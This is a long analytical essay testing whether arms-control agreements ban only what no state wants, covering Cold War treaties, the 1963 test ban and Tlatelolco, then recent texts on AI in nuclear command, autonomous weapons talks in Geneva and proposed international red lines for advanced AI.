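They found a similar pattern in arms control. The first agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at about the existing level. The second would have allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. By contrast, the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War required real sacrifices, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced.

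The superpowers' joint drafts fit this theory well. The Seabed Treaty's complaints procedure went unused, as the theory predicts for a shallow treaty. The biological convention was deep for the Soviet Union but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. Unlike Myrdal, Downs and his colleagues do not regard a shallow treaty as a deception. They object only when people take its success as proof that deeper agreements need no enforcement.

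One reply is that some deep treaties have worked without formal penalties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons. In its first year the two sides destroyed 1,269 missiles, 945 of them Soviet, according to the former scientific adviser writing in The New York Review of Books. Downs and colleagues accept that there is no easy answer to such cases, but say the agreements may look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was about to disappear. This explanation is a little too convenient, since it lets them discount the strongest counterexamples after the event. Later events fit their theory better, as the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

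They also concede that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The same changes can alter the depth of an existing treaty, which matters for the emptiness claim. Downs and colleagues suggest measuring depth against the situation or trend at signing. By that measure, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was very shallow in 1967 and would still count as shallow today, even if Russia wants such a weapon.

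A shallow agreement can also lead to a deeper one. Governments cut tariffs over several rounds of trade negotiations and strengthened the penalties as the rules became more demanding. The nearest parallel among the arms treaties is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties promised to negotiate on chemical weapons.

### Condemning one weapon and accepting another

A narrow rule might also make what it leaves out respectable without making it legal. In *The Legitimation of Violence*, af Jochnick and Normand (1994) argued that governments had deliberately written the laws of war to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values. They thought this made wartime violence easier to justify. On their account, this began with the first modern weapons ban, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 against explosive bullets, in which governments gave up a weapon that was unreliable and already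 obsolete. García Robles said almost the same about biological weapons.

Af Jochnick and Normand's main example was the 1991 war against Iraq. The American-led coalition repeatedly cited international law to condemn Iraq and praise its own restraint, and the war gained a reputation as one of the cleanest ever fought. They replied that most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000. They argued that people take "legal" to mean "just", although a legal war is only one that complies with a set of technical rules.

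This argument is more plausible than the claim that a treaty's silence creates a right, because it concerns what the public will tolerate rather than what a court would decide. It is also harder to prove. The coalition's speeches show that governments use the law to defend their conduct, but not that the bombing would have been lighter without a law to cite. Af Jochnick and Normand say only that the law may have increased the destruction. Governments justified bombing cities long before they had detailed rules on targeting. Without the rules, critics would also have had fewer grounds for accusing the coalition of violations.

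Later scholars applied the idea to particular weapons. Nina Tannenwald, who studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, found that the stigma against them had what she called permissive effects, because treating nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible helps make other very destructive weapons seem merely conventional. Neil Cooper raised a similar worry that the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs may make expensive precision weapons look better by comparison.

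These arguments have some force against the joint drafts, which banned weapons of mass destruction but not conventional weapons in the same places. But there is little sign that banning nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed made anyone think better of conventional weapons in orbit or microphones on the seabed. Most people had never heard of the microphones. The effect is probably strongest for weapons the public sees in use, such as bombs dropped on cities.

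There is also evidence that partial bans can lead to wider ones. Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, the possession of biological weapons in 1972 and the possession of chemical weapons in 1993. Restrictions on landmines preceded the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The International Court had thought the earlier treaties might foreshadow such a general ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

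Narrow bans do not always widen, and nothing comparable followed the bans on weapons in orbit or on the seabed. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* describes very little arms control in space beyond weapons of mass destruction, and only one major American attempt to negotiate it, in the late 1970s. Where bans did widen, there were also victims whose suffering people could see, or governments and campaigners who kept pressing for more, so it is difficult to say how much the first, narrow agreement contributed.

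### The test ban of 1963

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better case to measure because nuclear explosions, the main thing it restricted, can be counted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop them in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue them underground. The treaty was not one of the joint drafts offered to the Geneva committee, and contemporaries thought more of it than of some of those drafts. Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea*, for example, treated the seabed treaty as a much smaller achievement.

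The narrow treaty was a fallback from a ban on all testing. Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had called for such a ban in the mid-1950s because of radioactive fallout. In 1958 American, Soviet and British experts agreed that a worldwide network of seismic stations could tell underground explosions from earthquakes down to about one to five kilotons. Critics in Washington said the Soviet Union would cheat below that level, and American negotiators at first wanted as many as twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. By the end, Kennedy would accept no fewer than seven and Khrushchev no more than three.

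The table gives the yearly figures from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
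| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 |
| 1971 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 23 |

The adviser in The New York Review of Books wrote that both sides tested at a "far greater" annual rate after the treaty than before. This is only partly right. The United States carried out 251 tests in the eight years before 1963 and 338 in the eight years after, an increase of about a third. Soviet tests fell by about a third over the same periods, from 203 to 133. The claim is closer to the truth over the whole nuclear age. The American average rose from about 17 tests a year up to 1962 to about 24 between 1964 and 1992, when American testing stopped, but the Soviet average rose only from about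 16 to 18.

The treaty also did not start the American move to underground testing. The United States conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, the year before the treaty, and never conducted more in a later year. The Soviet Union, however, had tested underground only twice before 1963, and the treaty probably explains most of its switch.

The clearest effect is in the atmospheric columns, which fall to zero because neither side tested above ground or under water after 1963. Both sides had stopped testing once before, under a voluntary moratorium that began in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded 58 devices above ground or under water that year.

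French and Chinese testing suggests that atmospheric tests were still attractive and that the treaty did restrain its parties, although both superpowers might have moved underground anyway to avoid public anger about fallout. France never signed the treaty, and by 1966 it had tested underground thirteen times. Yet when it moved its testing from Algeria to the Pacific that year, it went back to atmospheric tests and carried out 46 of them by 1974. China, which also stayed out, tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The comparison is imperfect because neither country had the superpowers' experience.

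The critics have a better case that the treaty weakened demand for a complete ban. Fallout had given ordinary people a personal reason to oppose nuclear tests, and the treaty removed most of the fallout while the weapons laboratories kept testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also made their support for ratification conditional on a vigorous underground testing programme. The military treated a narrow ban as a reason to do more of what it left out, as it did in General Wheeler's testimony about space four years later. This differs from the permission claim as Mexico made it, because underground tests were already legal without the treaty.

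The attempt at a complete ban in 1963 had already failed over inspections, so it would be unfair to blame the treaty for that. It is harder to say whether the treaty delayed the next attempt. Its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all tests, and other governments later tried to use the treaty for that purpose. In 1987 the General Assembly called for a conference to consider turning the treaty into a complete ban, with 128 countries in favour and only the United States, Britain and France against.

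States agreed on a complete ban in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. It has not entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) nevertheless credits it with helping to establish a strong norm against testing. As of October 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in this century, most recently in 2017. The 1963 treaty may have contributed to this norm, but the complete ban came thirty-three years later, and the end of the Cold War probably explains more of the change.

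### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

When García Robles attacked the superpowers' drafts, he could offer the Treaty of Tlatelolco as an alternative. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in February 1967, Latin American states agreed not to make, acquire, test or use nuclear weapons, or to let anyone else station them on their territory. They wrote the text among themselves and then put two protocols to outside powers. Under Protocol I, countries with territories in the region would apply the same rules there. Under Protocol II, the nuclear powers would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

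Unlike in Geneva, the smaller states settled the main prohibition first, and the nuclear powers could only accept it, refuse it or attach conditions. On the day the UN General Assembly passed the environmental convention in 1976, it also passed a resolution about Protocol II, by 119 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and China voted in favour. The Soviet Union, the only one of the five nuclear powers that had not yet accepted the protocol, abstained along with several allies.

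The Soviet Union gave way within a few years, and all five powers ratified the protocol. They thereby made a binding promise about the use of their nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contained no such promise.

But the powers limited their promise. Britain and the United States said they would be free to reconsider if a party committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power. The Soviet Union reserved a similar right, and France said the promise did not affect its right of self-defence. The Latin American parties did not object. In 1996 the International Court of Justice mentioned these unopposed reservations when explaining why the regional treaties did not amount to a general ban on nuclear weapons, so the critics' own treaty is also some evidence for the other side.

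The Treaty of Tlatelolco is also open to part of the charge that its author made against others. Most of the first parties had no prospect of building a bomb and gave up little. The treaty mattered most for Argentina and Brazil, which had serious nuclear programmes, and for Cuba, where the Soviet Union had stationed missiles in 1962. It did not fully bind Argentina and Brazil until 1994, and Cuba joined only in 2002. Middle-sized states were evidently as reluctant as the superpowers to renounce an option they valued.

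The treaty still did better than most of the joint drafts in the long run. Every state in Latin America and the Caribbean now belongs to it, and states in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa later negotiated similar nuclear-free zones. The treaty could not reduce the superpowers' arsenals or stop their tests elsewhere. Regional states could set rules for the territory they controlled, but they could only ask the nuclear powers to restrict their own laboratories.

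## Agreements on AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Governments have agreed on only a few texts about military AI, and none is a treaty. The American and Chinese presidents made a joint statement about nuclear decisions in November 2024, and the UN General Assembly passed a wider resolution a year later. Since 2014, the parties to a convention on conventional weapons have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, in Geneva. They decided in November 2026 to start developing rules. There is less evidence about these texts than about the Cold War treaties because the governments' internal papers are still secret.

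### The statement in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Neither president signed anything. The readout doesn't define human control, provide a way to check compliance or set a date for further talks. The affirmation is a political statement that either government can abandon without notice, and Biden had only two months left in office.

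The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and calculates a 95 per cent chance that 200 missiles are on their way. It recommends one of three prepared responses, and the president has eight minutes to choose. If the president accepts the recommendation, a human has made the decision and the government has kept to the statement, even though the system supplied almost all the information the president used.

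France and Britain have a broader policy, which the General Assembly quoted in 2025. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions. The table compares the two commitments with the Assembly's own demand.

| Task | US–China statement | French and British policy | General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered if warning systems count as part of nuclear command |
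| Selecting targets in advance | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Advising a leader how to respond | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Carrying out the order | Probably not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |

### Whether either side wanted to automate the decision

The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was broader than the joint statement. A month before the meeting, General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. By the test set out at the start, the charge is true for the United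 States.

The charge is harder to judge for China, which publishes little about its nuclear planning. There is no public evidence that Beijing wanted machines to launch its weapons. However, the US Institute of Peace pointed out that China had never made such a statement before, so it had at least been unwilling to say so publicly. The Biological Weapons Convention is a reason for caution, because Kissinger assumed the Soviet Union saw little value in weapons it was about to develop on a huge scale. A promise about software is also very difficult to verify, since a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show who or what is authorised to fire the missile.

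In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker. Russia did not join the Lima statement. If faster missiles leave leaders less time to respond, automation could become more tempting. The Lima commitment might then restrict something a government wants, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may now do.

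The evidence for the permission claim is weak. Cotton's remark shows how an assurance about the final decision can make using AI in earlier stages sound acceptable, but he made it before the two presidents met. No government appears to have cited the Lima statement to justify using AI in warning or targeting. The diversion claim hardly applies, because one sentence in a press readout can't have taken much time from other negotiations.

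### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command

Mexico, which had voted against the environmental convention in 1976, led the work on a much broader resolution. Egypt thanked Mexico for this in the First Committee's debate, according to a United Nations transcript. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This goes beyond the launch decision because AI could distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to act, or produce false outputs that people trust too readily. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate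 decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

A system that recommends a launch and waits for approval does not initiate the decision autonomously, so a government could publish the requested policy and still rely heavily on automated advice. The general demand for control and oversight would cover such a system, but the resolution doesn't specify how much control is enough. The Assembly can't bind governments with a resolution of this kind, even one that uses the word "demands".

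The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States explained its position most clearly on a different military AI resolution, which the Assembly passed the same day. Its delegation said this second resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association connects both votes to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

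The text the Americans were criticising asked for very little. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, it arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea opposed. The United States evidently feared what such discussions might lead to.

The United States probably opposed the nuclear resolution for reasons other than wanting machines to make launch decisions. The resolution also covered the rest of the command system, asked governments to publish doctrine and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. It began by calling complete nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, a position that nuclear-armed states often resist. Any of these could explain the vote, and they suggest that the broader text would have required a concession from the United States that the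 Lima statement did not.

The resolution is also evidence against the permission claim. Its preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges other states to make similar declarations, and its main text calls for more. Mexico and its supporters used a narrow commitment by two nuclear powers to argue for a wider rule.

### The report on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, prepared a draft, and the group revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

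The December 2025 version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, a system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target. A drone is therefore not excluded just because a commander told it to destroy any tank it finds in a valley.

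The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) most wanted to protect the definition and the prohibitions when it commented on the next draft in August. At the group's session in March, delegations had stressed the urgent need for strong rules on human control, ethical standards and the protection of civilians, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

The largest cuts came at the end. On 4 September the group suspended its meeting, stopped the clock so that it would formally finish that day, and continued into the early hours of 5 September. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for roughly 15 hours in that session with the cameras off. The two countries had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled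 to keep up with the changes.

They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text also no longer refers to design and development, explainability or traceability. The text's scope narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

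The group still agreed on a definition, accepted that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply. In den Bosch called the report a monumental result. He told delegates that the risk-reduction measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the idea of predictability.

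### What falls outside the text

The final report has no numerical limits like the environmental convention's several hundred square kilometres. Several phrases nevertheless work as thresholds.

| Phrase or limit | What may fall outside it |
|---|---|
| "Without intervention by a human operator" | A weapon that proposes each target and waits a few seconds for approval |
| "Identify, select, and engage" | Software that finds targets for people to attack with other weapons |
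| Human control and judgment | Little is clearly excluded, because the required degree is left open |
| International humanitarian law | Use by police or border guards outside an armed conflict |

Software that finds targets is already important in war. According to the Washington Post, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. If people approved and carried out the strikes, the system was not an autonomous weapon under the December definition, however little time they spent on each target. The deleted rule on verifying targets addressed this problem most directly, but it might not have applied to separate planning software because the text was about autonomous weapons.

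The level of human control is just as uncertain. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, according to the transcript of a September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government could satisfy Russia's version by programming a target list in the morning and letting the weapon work through it all day. Cuba regretted that the text did not require meaningful control throughout a weapon's life.

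The charge that agreements ban only what neither side wants is persuasive for the September report. A weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal to use, so restricting it adds little. The deleted rules are better evidence of what the two powers wanted to keep. The American case is unusual because the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained safeguards similar to those rules. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, and the government had not published it by late September. An international rule that would have changed little for the Pentagon under the old directive could therefore have restricted what the Pentagon was about to permit.

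The permission claim is stronger here than for the Lima statement, because earlier drafts show what the delegates took out. A government defending an unpredictable weapon could argue that states had considered a predictability rule and rejected it. Brazil complained that the report also failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Panama tried to prevent this kind of argument by stating that nobody could interpret the report as overriding existing law. Türkiye wanted it on record that the report did not affect legitimate research and development, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye was, in a modest way, protecting what the text left out, but it did not claim that the report had created a new right. The General Assembly had also affirmed in December 2025 that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, so their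 use outside war is still regulated despite the report's narrower scope.

### Positions before the November conference

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing the negotiations in 2027. Mexico said it was time to move from deliberation to negotiation, and Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

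Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law. The United States wanted several more years to work out how existing law applied. It also wanted voluntary exchanges about national practice. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the United States largely preferred to let states set their own controls under existing law.

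China's delegate supported developing rules under the convention and wanted the parties to agree on a mandate, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. Singapore hoped for binding rules eventually, but thought a premature treaty without the states that make the weapons would have little effect.

The Philippines objected to treating the subject as mainly a matter for the great military powers. Sweden and Mexico made similar complaints in the 1960s, when Washington and Moscow chaired the talks and supplied a joint draft. The two no longer do either, but each can still block consensus, which gives them great influence over a text that others have written.

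The United States and Russia could oppose the same rules without coordinating. The Chinese report cites the East Asia Institute, a South Korean research organisation, which attributed the US position to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight and Russia's to distrust of Western-led rules. The institute also pointed to their shared status as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council.

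### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 30 days of negotiations on a binding protocol, spread over two years and finishing by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority supported the proposal early in the week, but that by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which usually means delegates have not agreed on them.

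On Friday the majority began to give way. The draft changed from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which delegates would presume to be a protocol, and then that presumption was dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to mentioning prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

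The parties now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should distinguish between weapons that humanitarian law forbids and those that states can merely regulate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

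The agreement bans nothing, but it is a mandate for talks, so whether the charge of emptiness applies depends on the text they produce. The superpowers' resistance suggests that a strong treaty would not be empty. In 1979 they were willing to ban radiological weapons, which neither had, whereas Russia and the United States are developing autonomous weapons and want to keep their options open. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) cites activists as saying that armies have used drones that can strike independently in some conflicts but have not introduced them widely. Governments could still act before the weapons become common, but commercial and military interests are already stronger than they were for weapons on the seabed.

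The diversion claim is plausible for these talks, although the work they may displace concerns the same weapons. States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which favours negotiations, also warned against moving the subject elsewhere. Two more years in Geneva may therefore delay a treaty among willing states, though the delay is partly their own choice, since no rule stops them from starting now. Panama had suggested reducing the time spent by cutting the group's meetings to five days if the group received another mandate like the old one.

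### What a cheap commitment can achieve

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, emphasised in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the Lima statement was the first of its kind on nuclear weapons between the United States and China. The usual defence of such an agreement is that rivals can start with something easy, learn to discuss a dangerous subject and create a standard for later. The Lima statement can still be useful even if the United States gave up nothing to make it. If one government later automated its launch decisions, the other could point to a specific broken commitment.

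The evidence that the statement opened talks is weak. According to the White House, it built on an existing dialogue about AI, so it was partly a result of talks. It has been more useful as a baseline, since the General Assembly quoted it in a resolution within thirteen months and asked other governments to follow it. But the United States voted against that resolution, so a baseline may have little influence on a government that helped set it.

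The Geneva talks provide somewhat better support for starting small. India pointed out that the September report builds on eleven earlier guiding principles and makes them more concrete. The report also gives all 128 parties a common definition, which a later ban would need and which the American delegate said they had long been unable to agree on. Even the American objection to informal discussions at the United Nations fits this defence, because it rests on the assumption that modest texts can lead to stronger ones.

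A baseline can also make later improvements harder. Delegates will begin the new talks with a report that lacks the rules on predictability and target verification that earlier drafts included. To restore those rules, they will need the agreement of the two governments that had them removed.

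## Proposed red lines for advanced AI

Governments have not agreed on a worldwide red line for advanced AI, so nobody can yet test the charge against a finished treaty. By December 2026 there were campaigners' texts, several US–China announcements, a United Nations forum and a British plan for an agreement in 2027. These contain enough proposed wording to assess who would have to give something up, which varies greatly from one red line to another.

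### The campaign and its deadline

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter launched on 22 September 2025 by the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state. The letter leaves the choice of lines to governments. This probably helped it attract signatures, but it also meant governments had no draft to negotiate.

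With less than four weeks left, the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The deadline was always ambitious. The Seabed Treaty took 23 months from the first Soviet draft to signature, even though only two governments controlled the text. The campaign allowed fifteen months and began without a draft. It asked only for a political agreement, which takes less time than a treaty, but the American government spent much of 2026 opposing worldwide rules on AI.

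Chinese and Western scientists had already set out more specific red lines in March 2024, when they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and that no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists also wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, whereas under the Cold War treaties a country that suspected a violation had to make the case itself.

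### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions the only concrete understanding the two had reached on AI.

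*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the new talks began in September as part of a trade negotiation. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that each side warn the other about AI incidents that threatened national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (quoted in Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

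After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two accounts side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

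The matching US and Chinese texts are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the identical drafts of 1967, because they ban nothing and neither government has asked other countries to sign them. The hotline limited no weapon but was still worth having. The charge of emptiness therefore doesn't apply to the channel, although there are practical doubts about it. The White House did not define "incident", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

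Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

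As Bessent described it, this commitment is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, not just nuclear ones. It is also weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, an officer who approves a software-generated list of 300 targets with one click has been involved in all 300 decisions.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This gives the diversion claim some support, because the United States has accepted a narrow bilateral exchange while resisting anything broader. But it would probably resist a broader agreement even without the talks, and no internal paper has yet emerged in which officials recommend the talks as a distraction, as American officials did with the seabed in 1969.

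### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but the resolution gives neither body a mandate to negotiate a treaty and restricts both to non-military matters, which excludes military uses of AI such as nuclear launch.

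Britain has the most developed plan for an agreement. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
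- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

If "AI does what we want", the first guardrail, were a binding condition for releasing a model, it would be very demanding, because no leading company could be sure of meeting it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The guardrail would be very weak if it were only an aim, since every company already shares it. The second and third guardrails would be easier to turn into duties, but developers would have to give up some secrecy.

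The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. American cooperation is doubtful. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The independent checks in Burnham's third guardrail might need such a body, or at least a network of national ones. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. It would therefore be asking other countries to accept limits that it hasn't yet imposed at home.

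| Text | Drafted by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Three nonprofit organisations | Open letter that names no specific lines |
| IDAIS statement | Chinese and Western scientists | Names specific lines but binds nobody |
| US–China announcements, September | The two governments | Set up a dialogue and an incident channel, with no limits |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | The two governments | Known mainly from officials' remarks and press reports |
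| UN resolution on the Global Dialogue | UN member states | In force, for non-military discussion only |
| Manchester Compact | The British government | Four aims; negotiations planned for 2027 |

### Five proposed lines

Companies build nearly all the leading AI systems, so the charge that a ban covers only what nobody wants to do must take into account what companies want as well as what governments want. The table tests this charge against five red lines that campaigners, scientists or officials have discussed. Its last two columns give a plausible threshold for each line and an activity that would fall just below it.

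| Proposed line | Do the leaders want the activity? | Threshold | Just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches nuclear weapons | No government admits to it | The final decision | Automated warnings and advice |
| AI helps people make mass-casualty weapons | Companies do not; a government with a secret programme might | A "substantial" increase in ability | Saving a skilled team a few months |
| AI copies itself | Not without permission | Explicit human approval | One approval that covers thousands of copies |
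| AI conducts AI research without human direction | Leading developers are moving towards it | Human direction | A person who sets the goal and reads the results |
| Governments use AI for mass surveillance | Many already do | "Mass" | Identifying everybody at one protest |

The charge applies most clearly to the proposed ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China have already said they want humans to make that decision, so as far as outsiders can tell, neither would give up anything by repeating it in a treaty. The ban would matter only if one of the governments later changed its mind.

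A red line against AI help with mass-casualty weapons is a more complicated case. No company wants its chatbot to explain how to spread a disease, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the level at which such risks would become intolerable. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention already requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons, though a company that only supplies information is not clearly developing one.

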